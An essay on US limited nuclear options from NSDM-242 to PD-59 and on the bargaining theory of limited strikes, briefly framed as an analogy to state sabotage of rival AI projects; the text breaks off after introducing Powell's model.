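# Limited Nuclear Options and Limited AI Sabotage as Bargaining Signals

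## The problem that limited strikes were meant to solve

A limited nuclear option is a planned strike with a few nuclear weapons on selected targets, meant to end a conflict on acceptable terms rather than to destroy the enemy. Until 1974, the US plan for nuclear war contained no attack smaller than about 2,500 warheads. In January of that year, President Richard Nixon signed a directive, NSDM-242, that made limited strikes US policy. The policy was meant to let a president in a war that was going badly fire a few weapons and keep thousands in reserve, giving Soviet leaders a reason to stop.

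Some strategists now expect states to sabotage a rival's AI project before it yields decisive power, and a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would use the threat of such sabotage as a deterrent. A small first attack could serve as a warning of worse to come, as the planners of 1974 hoped a small nuclear strike would.

### Coercion, denial and two kinds of target

Coercion means changing an opponent's choice by threatening or inflicting harm that will continue unless the opponent complies. A town council that fines drivers for parking on a narrow street is coercing them; they can still park there, but they have to pay. Deterrence is coercion that aims to keep someone from starting, as when a sign at the corner announces the fine. Compellence is coercion that aims to make someone stop or undo what they have already begun, as when the fine goes up every hour until the owner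 moves the car. Denial prevents the action whatever the opponent chooses. If the council installs concrete bollards along the kerb, even drivers willing to pay the fine can't park there.

A limited nuclear strike is mostly an attempt at compellence, because the enemy has already acted by the time a president orders one. Advocates of limited strikes also argued that having them ready would help to deter the war, and they usually put that argument first.

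James Schlesinger, Nixon's secretary of defense from mid-1973, set out the standard theory of deterrence in his annual report (Schlesinger 1974, *Strategic Forces*). The threatened retaliation has to be big enough to make the attacker's goal look unattainable or not worth the losses, and the attacker has to believe the threat. The threat also has to rest on visible forces that can survive a surprise attack and still strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. Schlesinger thought that the United States plainly had the forces, but he worried about whether an attacker would believe the threat.

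Strategists also argued over what to target. Counterforce means targeting the enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear forces (missile silos and bomber bases, for example), rather than its cities. Assured destruction is the ability to devastate an attacker's society even after absorbing its first strike. In the 1960s American officials wanted to be sure they could kill between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and destroy between half and three-quarters of Soviet industry. Schlesinger explained that beyond those levels each extra dollar added very little damage, while officials feared that levels well below them might not deter a desperate or irrational leader. He estimated that the United States in 1974 could still kill more than 30 percent of the population and destroy more than 75 percent of the industry, even after a more effective attack than he believed any adversary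 could deliver.

These figures were mainly a standard for deciding how many weapons to buy. The plan for using the weapons was a separate and rather different document.

### The war plan that Nixon inherited

The Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP, was the United States plan for general nuclear war. Much of it is still secret. A good part of what outsiders know about its shape under Nixon comes from *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People is …* (Burr, 2005), a collection of declassified papers gathered for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The plan began around 1960 as one massive strike on the Soviet Union and its allies. The Kennedy administration divided it into five options, a structure that lasted until the mid-1970s.

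The planners sorted targets into three tasks. ALPHA covered Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces outside cities, along with the top military and political command centres. BRAVO covered conventional forces outside cities, such as barracks and tactical airfields. CHARLIE covered nuclear forces inside cities and 70 percent of the urban and industrial sector. Each option combined these tasks, either for striking first, on intelligence that a Soviet attack was imminent, or for striking back. Burr gives the following approximate figures for 1971:

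| Option | Tasks | Weapons | Installations to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA | 3,200 | 1,700 |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,500 | 2,200 |
| Pre-emptive | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,200 | 6,500 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO | 3,200 | 2,100 |
| Retaliatory | ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE | 4,000 | 6,400 |

The options covered a narrow range, with the smallest pre-emptive option using about three-quarters as many weapons as the largest. A president responding to a Soviet attack, even one by a single missile, had no option on this list that used fewer than 3,200 weapons.

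The president could order "withholds", which spared particular targets. He might leave the command centres in Moscow and Beijing standing so that there was somebody to talk to, or spare whole countries, such as China, Poland or Romania, that had stayed out of the war. But the attack remained very large even with withholds. Dropping China removed about 600 weapons at most.

A government working group reviewed nuclear policy in June 1973, and the State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* gives the figure of 2,500 warheads for the smallest option in recent revisions of the plan. Burr's figure of 3,200 may differ because the plan changed after 1971 or because the count was done differently, but it is hard to tell from the published record. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because a government with even 2,500 warheads heading for its territory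 would have little reason to take them for a warning.

The working group noted that regional commanders had contingency plans for limited nuclear use, and that NATO's supreme commander had his own strike plan. The planning staffs could also, in principle, draw up new limited attacks. But there was no national policy on what a small strike was for, so nobody had prepared one that a president could use in a crisis.

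Nixon received his first briefing on the SIOP at the Pentagon on 27 January 1969, a week after he took office. He and Henry Kissinger, his national security assistant, were startled, in part because they could not imagine using any of the options in a crisis over Europe, the Middle East or Asia. In May Nixon joined an exercise aboard the airborne command post, and his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Nixon obviously worried about "the lightly tossed about millions of deaths". A staff study from that February had estimated that American retaliation would kill 90 million people in the Soviet Union, or 40 percent of the population, even if the Soviet Union had struck first.

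The counterforce options had a further defect, and to my reader's eye it may be the most damaging one.

The smallest attacks in the American nuclear war plan were meant to destroy Soviet nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union could fire them, but by the early 1970s they could no longer do this. A study for a committee that Kissinger chaired found that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability", and so could do little to limit damage to the United States or its allies. Even the smallest attack was therefore large enough to provoke full retaliation that it could not prevent.

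### Why the threat lost its force

All of this mattered more because the Soviet Union could strike back. Through the 1950s and into the 1960s, the United States had far more nuclear strength, and it could threaten massive retaliation against attacks almost anywhere with some hope that Moscow would believe it. But doubts about that threat began before the United States lost its lead. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr 2020) quotes analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research arm, who concluded in 1952 that large-scale use of nuclear weapons against cities by both sides "would not fall short of national suicide".

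By September 1963, a secret study estimated 30 million American casualties even if the United States struck first. Kennedy, who had never heard so high a figure, remarked that a pre-emptive strike was "not possible for us", according to the National Security Archive. The military still kept pre-emption in the plan.

According to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on the period, Nixon learned with some surprise on taking office that the Soviet Union had reached rough nuclear parity with the United States in the eight years since he had been vice president. Time's *Nixon's World* lists 1,440 Soviet intercontinental missiles to America's 1,054 by early 1971, while the United States still led in submarine-launched missiles by 656 to 350. These totals mattered less than what each arsenal could do after being attacked. As Nixon (1970) told Congress in *United States Foreign Policy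 for the 1970's*, each country could now inflict unacceptable damage on the other, no matter which struck first.

Suppose the Soviet Union fired a few missiles at American military bases and killed relatively few civilians. The president could order one of the five options, knowing that the surviving Soviet forces would destroy American cities in return, or he could do nothing. Soviet leaders could foresee this choice and conclude that he would probably do nothing, so the threat of massive retaliation would not deter a small attack. Schlesinger publicly conceded that Americans themselves found it hard to believe they would carry out the threat in such a case. He wrote that doing so would be "utter folly" unless the enemy had attacked American or allied cities.

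Nixon had raised the same problem in his foreign policy report to Congress in February 1970. He asked whether a president facing a nuclear attack should be "left with the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians", when the slaughter of Americans was certain to follow. A year later, in the passage that the University of Groningen reprints as *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, he said that he and his successors must not be limited to that option.

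The question was a little unfair as a description of the SIOP. The plan had five options, and the working group found that most of its weapons went to military targets, contrary to public belief. But the complaint was still valid, because thousands of warheads on military targets would have killed enormous numbers of people and left Soviet leaders with both the means and the motive to reply in full. Kissinger worried about a more immediate effect, and told colleagues in June 1972 that the government risked paralysis in a crisis because it had no plans short of an all-out SIOP response. In a January 1974 memorandum, which appears in the State Department's *National Security Policy*, he told Nixon that the idea of winning a war through virtually unlimited nuclear exchanges had become "increasingly irrational".

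There is a decent argument that the gap was not serious, because even a doubtful threat can deter when the threatened harm is great enough. If, for illustration, a small attack would bring Moscow a gain of 1 unit and massive retaliation would do it 1,000 units of harm, then any chance of retaliation above one in a thousand ought to deter it. This logic is sound but limited. Some officials also saw little need for change. The Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in 1969 that the SIOP was fine as it stood and that tampering would weaken it. At a meeting that May, R. Jack Smith of the CIA called a limited Soviet strike the "least likely contingency".

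Schlesinger replied first that a leader in a desperate crisis may think he would lose a great deal by holding back, so the gain from attacking is no longer small. His second and better reply was that nobody can guarantee that deterrence will hold, and once it fails, a threat that was probably good enough no longer helps the president. That seems right, but it establishes only that the president would want a smaller option, not whether using it would work. The working group wrote only that the credibility of large-scale retaliation "may have become seriously eroded" for anything less than a massive attack on the United States, and admitted that no one was even highly confident of knowing what would deter the Soviet Union or China.

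### The allies' version of the problem

The threat was even weaker as a deterrent to attacks on American allies. The United States had promised to defend its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. If the Soviet Union attacked West Germany, keeping that promise would mean an American president putting New York at risk to defend Hamburg, while New York was still untouched. By Schlesinger's account, allied governments had doubted for more than a decade that a president would do this.

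In private, Nixon also doubted the American nuclear guarantee to NATO. According to the State Department's *Minutes of National Security Council Meeting* from February 1969, Kissinger observed that the United States no longer had the first-strike capability it had possessed in 1962, which had mattered particularly for NATO. Nixon later called the nuclear umbrella over the alliance "a lot of crap" and said the United States did not have it. Minutes after that, he wanted to make sure American forces kept targeting the Soviet missiles aimed at Europe, because the allies were sensitive about this.

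Smaller nuclear strikes did not obviously suit the Europeans either. According to an American government paper in the National Security Archive's collection, the United States and its European allies could never fully agree because a war with short-range, tactical weapons would do most of its damage in Europe, whereas a strategic exchange would mainly hit the United States and the Soviet Union. European governments therefore had some reason to prefer a threat large enough to prevent any war, while the United States had some reason to want intermediate options. Many allies had read NATO's earlier strategy as a promise of massive retaliation. In May 1967, under American leadership, the alliance accepted "flexible response", which allowed it to begin with a limited conventional, and possibly nuclear, reply. In 1973, the smallest option in the American nuclear plan supporting this strategy still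 called for 2,500 warheads.

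## What NSDM-242 ordered

Kissinger spent most of Nixon's first term asking the Pentagon for smaller nuclear options and got very little. RAND and the Air Force had already studied "selective nuclear operations" in a series known as NU-OPTS, and Schlesinger had worked on an early study, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society, an American foreign-policy association. But the head of Strategic Air Command told a visitor in April 1973 that his planners would need a presidential directive before they could design limited attacks. The directive took two studies and nearly two years to produce.

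### Two studies and a signature

In early 1972 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, whether the existing war plans gave a president enough flexibility in a crisis. Burr (2005) notes in *The Nixon Administration, the SIOP, and the Search for Limited Nuclear Options* that the Pentagon had still not declassified the Foster panel's report eleven years after the National Security Archive requested it. But a summary is available in *DOD Strategic Targeting Study Briefing* (1972), which one of Kissinger's aides wrote that July to prepare him for a meeting with Foster. The aide had obtained the material without Laird's approval and reminded Kissinger not to reveal that he had seen it.

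The aide complained that the existing plan's only objective was to win the war by destroying the enemy. Its planners also assumed that one side would open with a major attack, which he thought "perhaps the least likely scenario". The panel instead wanted to stop the war quickly, before the destruction grew. It proposed four major attacks, much like the existing options in the SIOP, and twelve selected attacks, each a smaller package of the same targets. It also proposed limited attacks but left them largely undefined. A special planning staff would prepare some in advance and design others during a crisis.

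Laird put the proposals to Nixon on 26 December 1972, shortly before leaving office. Philip Odeen of the National Security Council staff was sympathetic but warned Kissinger that the analysis of limited attacks lacked detail, and that nobody had settled how far the United States should go in buying new forces to carry them out. In February 1973 Kissinger ordered a wider review, NSSM-169. Foster again chaired the group, joined by officials from the State Department and the CIA. This was the working group that counted 2,500 warheads in the smallest existing option. Payne and Costlow (2023), in *Back to the Future*, call this second group the "Foster panel", while Burr uses the name for the first, so accounts of the period are easy to misread.

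In June 1973, the working group mainly proposed planning for escalation control, the ability of both sides to keep a conflict below a given level of violence and to stop it. The group had little confidence that counterforce strikes could limit damage, and proposed instead to give Soviet leaders reasons to hold back their weapons. It estimated that the military would need about two years to turn the new policy into working plans.

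At a meeting on 9 August, Kissinger told the Joint Chiefs of Staff to start planning as though Nixon had already approved the directive, because he feared that "someone might decide to take a run at us". In December Winston Lord, one of his close advisers, sent him a paper in which State Department planners warned that limited nuclear options might weaken deterrence and make officials overconfident about nuclear escalation in many situations. Kissinger wrote on it, "Good paper though I disagree with much of it."

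The Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 delayed the directive, and the draft reached Nixon in January 1974. In the accompanying memorandum, *Nuclear Policy*, Kissinger asked for authority to sign the directive himself. Nixon initialled his approval, circled the words "me to sign" and wrote "RN will sign". He signed on 17 January.

### What the planners had to do

Kissinger told Nixon that, before NSDM-242, no president had given the military any guidance on how to plan for a nuclear conflict. NSDM-242 set out principles, which Schlesinger turned into instructions on 3 April in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons* (1974).

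If deterrence failed, the aim was "early war termination", on terms acceptable to the United States and its allies and at the lowest possible level of conflict. Pursuing one of these goals can undermine another. A president can usually end a war early by making concessions, and may get better terms by attacking harder, but that raises the level of conflict. Someone would have to choose between these goals during the war, probably in a hurry.

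NSDM-242 called for a wide range of limited options, each with clear boundaries. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Doctrine* (1977), a later explanation of the policy, applies these boundaries to the level, scope and duration of the violence. For illustration, a president might attack only airfields outside the Soviet Union, use only aircraft already based in Europe, and stop after one raid. Schlesinger's guidance said the boundaries were meant to signal a desire to keep the war limited. According to Burr, Nixon also wanted the options to show an adversary that the situation was serious. A strike therefore had to threaten the adversary and reassure it at the same time.

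Planners had to spare some targets for two reasons. They had to leave alone some things that enemy leaders valued highly, so that those leaders still had something to lose. Schlesinger's guidance describes these targets as "hostage" and says that the United States should threaten to destroy them later to coerce the enemy into negotiating. Planners also had to provide options that spared the enemy's highest command centres, along with the sensors and communications its leaders would need to identify the kind of attack under way. A government that has lost its radar and telephones can't tell a small attack from a large one or order its own forces to hold fire.

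The targets that the United States spared could serve as hostages only if it could still destroy them later. The guidance therefore called for forces with "trans-attack stability", meaning that commanders could be confident of holding them back through a long conflict and then using them promptly and effectively. Submarines at sea suit this better than bombers on a runway, which a president might have to use quickly or lose. The working group also proposed a "swing force", drawn from each of the main kinds of strategic weapon. It would stay in reserve even after a major war, so that nobody could blackmail the United States afterwards, but the president could also use it for limited attacks. Each warhead used that way would shrink the reserve.

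The SIOP kept its large attacks in case control failed. Kissinger told Nixon that their purpose had changed from "wholesale destruction" to keeping the Soviet Union from an early return to major-power status, limiting damage to the United States and preserving a reserve. In practice the new attacks would have looked much like the old ones. Schlesinger's guidance told planners to inflict moderate damage on facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet and Chinese war-supporting economies. It also told them to aim at least one weapon at an industrial facility in each of the top 250 Soviet and top 125 Chinese urban areas, ranked by economic worth.

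Residential buildings were no longer targets in their own right. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *NSDM 242 Targeting Study* (1975) suggests that this change could "reduce the moral onus associated with US nuclear doctrine". It adds that substantial numbers of people would still die unless the Soviets or Chinese evacuated their cities, and that the total number of aiming points would not change much. People living near a tank factory would probably have been no safer.

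Kissinger's draft also gave the Pentagon three months to submit a first set of limited options for Nixon's approval, and required officials to review the available options every quarter after that. A year after NSDM-242 was signed, the Pentagon's draft report to the president described plans for more limited use as still being prepared.

The government was unsure how new the policy was. The working group had called escalation control a "major departure" from existing policy for using nuclear weapons. Kissinger told Nixon that the directive would instruct departments to treat the guidance as an evolution, not a sharp break, mainly to avoid alarming allies and Congress. The working group's description fit the ideas better, but the plans for large attacks changed much less.

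### Four classes of plan

By 1974 the panel's three classes had become four. The working group warned that the classes were not entirely distinct and that little depended on separating them strictly.

| Class | What it would attack | When planners would prepare it |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Military targets across the Soviet bloc or China, with or without the economy and government | In advance, as part of the SIOP |
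| Selected | One type of threat or one region, such as Soviet naval bases | In advance, as a piece of a major option |
| Limited | Fixed targets, generally in a smaller attack than a selected option | In advance, in a crisis or during the war |
| Regional | Enemy forces in the field, using weapons already in the theatre | In outline beforehand, in detail shortly before use |

The April guidance listed eleven selected options and four major ones, two covering the Soviet Union and its allies and two covering China and its allies. For each selected option, the Office of the Secretary of Defense set out the targets, what planners must not hit, and what the president could choose to spare. One standard restriction protected major urban areas of 100,000 people or more. It also covered any target outside those areas whose destruction would moderately damage at least a tenth of their housing, measured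 by floor space, though planners could make exceptions.

Enemy leaders were less consistently protected than the general principle suggests. Eight of the eleven selected options ruled out attacks on the national government, its military command and its warning sensors. But the two options against the Soviet nuclear forces that threatened the United States and NATO's cities also targeted Soviet command centres and sensors, unless the president decided to spare them. Another option targeted China's national leadership and command. In the largest attack on the Soviet Union, the president could spare whole countries but had no separate option to spare the government in Moscow. The rule against attacking leaders was firm for attacks on ports and barracks but weaker for attacks on missiles, when both sides would most have needed someone in Moscow who could still order a halt.

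Limited options received far less attention than the larger ones. The guidance gives them three purposes: to show the Soviet Union or China that a local conflict involved vital American interests, to gain or increase a military advantage in that conflict, and to answer a limited nuclear attack. It has no annex of targets for limited options, as it does for the larger ones, and doesn't specify how many weapons a limited option should use. Burr suggests that this may reflect the difficulty of creating plausible limited options. That seems likely, though another reason was that a strike meant to fit a particular crisis is hard to plan before anyone knows what the crisis is.

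The working group envisaged that the president and the secretary of defense would set the political objective for an option. The Joint Chiefs would then quickly develop and assess the option with the commanders who held the weapons, and the president would choose. For a regional option, the commander in the area would do the detailed planning, while Washington would set the rules of engagement and could change or reject his proposal. All this would take practice. According to the State Department's copy of the group's report, procedures for releasing nuclear weapons overseas were slow, and senior officials in Washington had not rehearsed them. The Foster panel's proposal for a special planning staff had by now become an instruction to the Pentagon to recommend a senior staff that could advise the president in a crisis.

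### Suicide, surrender and more accurate missiles

NSDM-242 was secret, but Schlesinger described parts of the policy to reporters in January 1974, before Nixon had signed the directive. By Burr's account, Schlesinger added his own emphasis on counterforce. The press named the policy the "Schlesinger Doctrine".

Schlesinger made the full case in his annual report on 4 March. The Air & Space Forces Association's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* (2006) reprints the central passages, including the well-known line that the United States needed options "other than suicide or surrender". Suicide meant a massive attack that would bring a massive reply, and surrender meant doing nothing. Schlesinger credited the idea to Kennedy and argued that the need had grown since then, because Soviet missiles could now make selective attacks on targets other than cities.

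He wanted a series of measured responses that bore some relation to the provocation and had some prospect of ending the fighting before general war. He also wanted the Soviet Union to know about them, because he expected them to remove the temptation to try a small attack. The forces for assured destruction would stay in reserve even after a war had begun. He called this "intrawar deterrence" and hoped it would persuade an enemy already fighting not to attack American and allied cities.

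The slogan is a strong argument for having more choices, but it oversimplifies what those choices would achieve. A limited strike might still end in suicide by setting off the general war it was meant to avoid. The slogan also leaves out conventional forces. When the Joint Chiefs described the policy in 1977, they put conventional weapons first and limited nuclear options second, "if necessary".

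Much of the argument that followed was about hardware. On paper, Nixon's government separated employment policy (how to use existing weapons) from acquisition policy (which weapons to buy). On the day he signed NSDM-242, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 191* (1974) ordered a separate study of what to buy. The working group had already accepted the Pentagon's judgment that the forces planned for 1974 could carry out a useful part of the new policy. Schlesinger said publicly that the new policy did not imply major new strategic weapons or spending.

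This is correct but incomplete. A president who wanted to fire ten existing warheads at airfields needed little more than a plan and a way to send the order. One could reasonably support that plan and oppose a new missile, or the reverse.

In June 1972, when Schlesinger chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, he told colleagues that limited strikes would be possible only if American land-based missiles became accurate enough to destroy hardened nuclear targets, such as missile silos. As secretary of defense he asked for more accurate weapons, and his annual report called for enough accuracy to destroy only the intended target and avoid widespread damage around it. A more accurate missile can destroy the same target with a smaller warhead and kill fewer people nearby. But greater accuracy also makes a large missile force better at destroying the other side's silos in a first strike, and a Soviet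 planner could not know which use an American president intended.

The working group had warned that, without separate rules on what to buy, people with favourite weapons programmes would use the new policy to lobby for them in the Pentagon and Congress. By 1977 the Joint Chiefs were complaining that outsiders often mistook greater flexibility for "a silo-busting policy" or a bid for a disarming first strike. The Chiefs were right about the directive, but the critics had a fair reason for treating the two together, since the same man was defending both in the same report.

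### Carter's review and PD-59

The first general war plan written under the new guidance, SIOP-5, took effect in early 1976. Jimmy Carter became president a year later, and on 31 March 1977 his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, asked the Pentagon to state American nuclear doctrine and to advise whether to keep or cancel NSDM-242 and its limited options.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff answered on 9 May that Carter should keep both. They accepted the earlier argument against relying on massive retaliation or counterforce, and thought controlling escalation was the most promising way left to limit damage. They described their limited options as generally small attacks on fixed targets. Before carrying out a limited option, they said, commanders would normally put the rest of the nuclear force on alert to discourage a larger reply.

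They also disclosed that work on the options had concentrated on plans to support a general military campaign in one theatre of war. Some of these plans "could be considered for possible political application", and the Chiefs wanted officials from the State Department and the National Security Council to help develop options with national political and military aims. So three years after Nixon's order, the United States had plans for small nuclear attacks, but military staffs had designed most of them to help win a regional battle, and getting an enemy government to reconsider was largely a hoped-for by-product.

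Harold Brown, Carter's secretary of defense, agreed in August that NSDM-242 should stay for the time being, partly because turning a replacement into a new war plan would take two or more years and the military needed some policy in the meantime. He also reported that the Pentagon had never fully carried out several of Nixon's instructions, including those on crisis management and presidential review of the plans. Brzezinski, in *Secretary Brown’s Response to Questions on Our Nuclear War Procedures and Doctrine*, told Carter that exercises required under the directive had never taken place and that the country had only part of the capability to implement its doctrine.

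Carter replaced NSDM-242 with Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) in the summer of 1980, on 25 July according to Payne and Costlow. Odom and Welch, both on Brzezinski's staff, had sent him the final draft on 9 May in *Nuclear Employment PD* (1980). Brown had announced the thinking behind PD-59 in January 1979 and named it the "countervailing strategy". It was meant to ensure that a Soviet leader considering an attack would find no plausible outcome he could regard as a victory.

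Carter's drafters kept much of the 1974 policy. Deterrence was still the first objective, and if it failed, the United States would try to end the war on acceptable terms. Planners still had to prepare options in advance, limit damage to cities where they could and keep a secure reserve. The drafters enlarged the reserve and moved the targeting of China into it. They also wanted every command with nuclear weapons to have staff who could write new plans at short notice, and they wanted the president or his deputies to take part in at least two exercises a year. Both requirements were an attempt to finish what Nixon had ordered.

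Nixon's plan for general war had concentrated on preventing Soviet recovery afterwards, but Burr reports that Carter's officials gave a lower priority to destroying the economic targets that recovery would need. The draft of PD-59 called for the ability to aim the first response mainly at Soviet military forces and the system of command and political control. Options for attacking political control had to be ready for use either promptly or after a long delay, so sparing the leaders with whom Washington would negotiate became more clearly a matter of choice. The draft also required the Pentagon to judge new weapons by how well they supported the plans for using them, which linked weapons procurement to planning for their use, two subjects that Nixon's government had tried to keep separate.

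Payne and Costlow, who admire the 1973 review, treat PD-59 as an extension of it. That is fair for the menu of options and the reserve, but the reasoning had moved some way from the 1974 idea of a limited strike as a warning shot. PD-59's drafters wanted to preserve "the possibility of bargaining effectively", which they thought depended on "fighting successfully" enough to keep the Soviet Union from achieving its war aims. They relied more on denial and less on what a small strike could communicate by itself.

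The draft memorandum urging Carter to sign the directive also argued that Brown could then refer to it publicly. This would help convince the Soviet Union and the allies that a crisis would not leave Washington stuck "between cataclysmic options and capitulation".

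## How a limited strike is meant to change an opponent's decision

Nixon's planners were using an idea that civilian strategists had worked out more than a decade earlier. In *Limited Strategic War*, a 1962 collection of essays edited by Klaus Knorr and Thornton Read, Morton Kaplan treated limited retaliation as a bargaining process. Much of the reasoning came from the economist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) argued that enemies nearly always have some interests in common. Two nuclear powers may want opposite things in Germany, for example, but both want their own cities to survive.

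Limited strikes depend on this mixture, because an enemy with nothing left to protect has no reason to stop.

### What the enemy has to believe

A trade union uses much the same method when it calls a one-day walkout over a pay rise. Its members give up a day's wages to show how much they want the rise. The walkout does the employer little damage, but an employer that had thought they would never strike may now take the possibility of a month-long stoppage more seriously. It may also expect them to return to work if it agrees to the rise.

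If Soviet armies were advancing through West Germany and the United States destroyed a few airfields with nuclear weapons, Soviet leaders would need to know what Washington wanted them to do, such as halt or withdraw. Without a clear demand, they would know that the United States had hurt them but not how to prevent the next attack. Kissinger gave this little attention at first. An official's note in the National Security Archive, apparently from 1972, describes him concentrating on the president's options and putting aside, "with virtually no comment", public statements of policy and what to tell the allies. He seemed to think these could wait until the plans were right. It is hard to design a strike to communicate a demand before choosing the demand, though planning in that order makes sense for most military operations.

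The United States also has to lose something by striking, or at least put itself in danger. Soviet leaders would learn little from an announcement of determination, since any government can make one. They would learn more from an act that a government would have avoided if it were unwilling to continue.

The choice of target affects how much danger the attacker accepts. At a meeting in April 1977, the strategist Colin Gray said that Western Europeans would want the Soviet Union itself to suffer for damage to their countries, instead of "hostage Poles, East Germans and Rumanians" (*Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory panel on tactical nuclear warfare*, reprinted in a journal as Wellnitz, 2024). He also understood why Americans hesitated to invite direct attacks on North America. A strike on an airfield in Poland would be safer for Americans than one on an airfield in Russia, and so weaker evidence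 that they were prepared to accept serious danger.

This evidence is useful only if Soviet leaders are unsure about American resolve, meaning how much harm or risk the United States will accept before it gives way. If they believe the United States will keep going, they don't need a demonstration. If they are certain that no president would risk New York for Hamburg, they may see a few nuclear explosions as a last gesture before negotiations. Their estimate of American resolve would depend partly on what they thought the United States had at stake. Gray wanted Americans to treat defending Western Europe as equivalent to defending California or Maine, but he thought it unreasonable to expect every future American government to run such risks.

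A limited strike must also carry a believable threat of more damage. Soviet leaders can't recover the airfields by stopping, so the damage already done gives them no reason to stop. Marc Kilgour and Frank Zagare, who use game theory to study deterrence, observe in *Explaining Limited Conflicts* (2007) that many theorists assumed general war would be the worst outcome for everyone. Under that assumption, starting one is irrational, and a threat to start one is hard to believe. Schelling even suggested that leaders might pretend to be irrational. Limited retaliation avoids some of this difficulty because the next step the United States threatens is another small strike, which a sane president might conceivably order.

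Finally, Soviet leaders have to expect that the harm will end if they comply. Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) treats this assurance as part of the threat, since a victim that expects punishment either way has nothing to gain by giving in. Keeping the strike small is supposed to make the assurance more believable. Warden's briefing slides, *Limited Nuclear War* (2018), describe limits as a signal that a state's aggression is bounded and as a way to keep the likely consequences acceptable. But the size of a strike is poor evidence of what the attacker will do after the enemy has stopped, especially if the attacker is visibly preparing larger strikes to make its threat believable.

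### Limited retaliation and brinkmanship

A small nuclear strike could coerce an opponent in two ways. In limited retaliation, a state inflicts bounded damage to make its threat of further damage more believable. In brinkmanship, it raises the risk, shared by both sides, that events will run out of control. Schelling called this a threat that "leaves something to chance", because a general war could start without anyone deciding to start it.

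The two methods give the opponent different reasons to stop. Suppose the opponent values its conquest at 50 and would lose 1,000 in a general war. If another week of fighting carries a 6 percent chance of such a war, the expected loss is 60, which is more than the conquest is worth. The opponent should then stop, even if it is quite sure that the striking state would never start a general war on purpose. The striking state still needs resolve, because it runs the same 6 percent risk and has to want the outcome enough to bear it, but it doesn't have to convince anyone that it would start a general war deliberately.

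Limited retaliation works best when both sides are in control, whereas brinkmanship depends on the risk that they will lose it. The same ten warheads could serve both purposes, and a president might hope that they would. But the clear boundaries that NSDM-242 requires reduce the risk of losing control. If the United States could guarantee that a nuclear war in Germany would stay there, Soviet leaders would know they could keep fighting without risking Moscow.

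Kilgour and Zagare doubt that leaders behave as the theory of brinkmanship predicts. They argue that American and Soviet leaders were extremely cautious in the worst crises of the Cold War, and that statesmen have never made a habit of reckless commitments. This is good evidence that leaders rarely choose to increase the danger, but weaker evidence that the danger does not affect them, since the fear of losing control would also make them cautious.

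Until the late 1980s, most mathematical work on nuclear deterrence dealt with brinkmanship. Robert Powell extended this work to limited retaliation (Powell 1989, *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*). Powell (1990) then argued that the two strategies are fundamentally similar, because both are ways to make a threat credible when any use of force might end in mutual devastation.

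### How a strike changes a belief

In an example with invented numbers, one state (the target) has seized territory that it values at 50, and another (the striker) wants it to give the territory up. The target will eventually lose 100 by refusing if the striker is resolute, and nothing if the striker is irresolute and backs down. The target initially believes there is a 30 percent chance that the striker is resolute, so its expected loss from refusing is 30. That is less than the 50 it hopes to keep, so it refuses. A limited strike has to raise the target's estimate above 50 percent to change that decision.

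Now the striker carries out a limited nuclear attack. Suppose that resolute states would do this 90 percent of the time, and that the danger would deter irresolute states from doing it all but 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 crises like this one, 30 would involve a resolute state, and 27 of those states would strike. The other 70 would involve an irresolute state, and 14 of those would strike. Resolute states would therefore carry out 27 of the 41 strikes, or about 66 percent. The target's expected loss rises to 66, so it stops.

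If the strike involved little loss or risk for the state ordering it, irresolute states would order it more often. If they did so 80 percent of the time, there would be 56 strikes from irresolute states and still only 27 from resolute ones. A target that had just been hit would then put the chance of facing a resolute state at about 33 percent. It would have learned almost nothing, so it would continue.

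| What the target sees | Chance that the striker is resolute | Expected loss from continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% | 30 | Continue |
| A strike that irresolute states order 20% of the time | 66% | 66 | Stop |
| A strike that irresolute states order 80% of the time | 33% | 33 | Continue |
| No strike, when irresolute states order one 20% of the time | 5% | 5 | Continue |

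In the last row, the president holds back. Because the target expects a resolute state to strike, it lowers its estimate of the chance that he is resolute from 30 percent to about 5 percent. If he had no limited options, the target would learn little from his restraint.

The result depends on the target's starting belief. If the target had put the chance that the attacker was resolved at 10 percent instead of 30, the same costly strike would raise it only to 33 percent, and the target would continue.

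Assurance matters because the target will concede only if it thinks doing so is likely enough to prevent further damage. In the same example, after the costly strike, the target expects to lose about 16 more than it gains by continuing. But if it sees more than a roughly 24 percent chance that a resolute striker would do the full 100 of damage even after the target gave the territory back, continuing becomes the better choice again. The target may then continue even though the strike has convinced it that the striker is dangerous.

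The example simplifies heavily by assuming that irresolute states order the strike a fixed 20 percent of the time. If such strikes reliably made targets stop, these states would have a good reason to bluff more often. The strike would keep working until they ordered it about 39 percent of the time. Beyond that, targets would do better to ignore it. A strike's credibility therefore depends on how often irresolute states bluff, which in turn depends on how well bluffing works. To handle this circularity, theorists need a model in which both sides choose.

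### Powell's game

Powell described limited retaliation as a game of sequential bargaining with incomplete information. In outline, two states take turns, and each can either give way or increase the pressure by inflicting limited damage, after which its opponent faces much the same choice. Each state knows its own resolve, meaning how much it would endure before giving in, but its opponent has to estimate this and can revise the estimate as the exchange continues. Powell looked for equilibria, in which neither state could do better by changing its plan while the other kept to its own.

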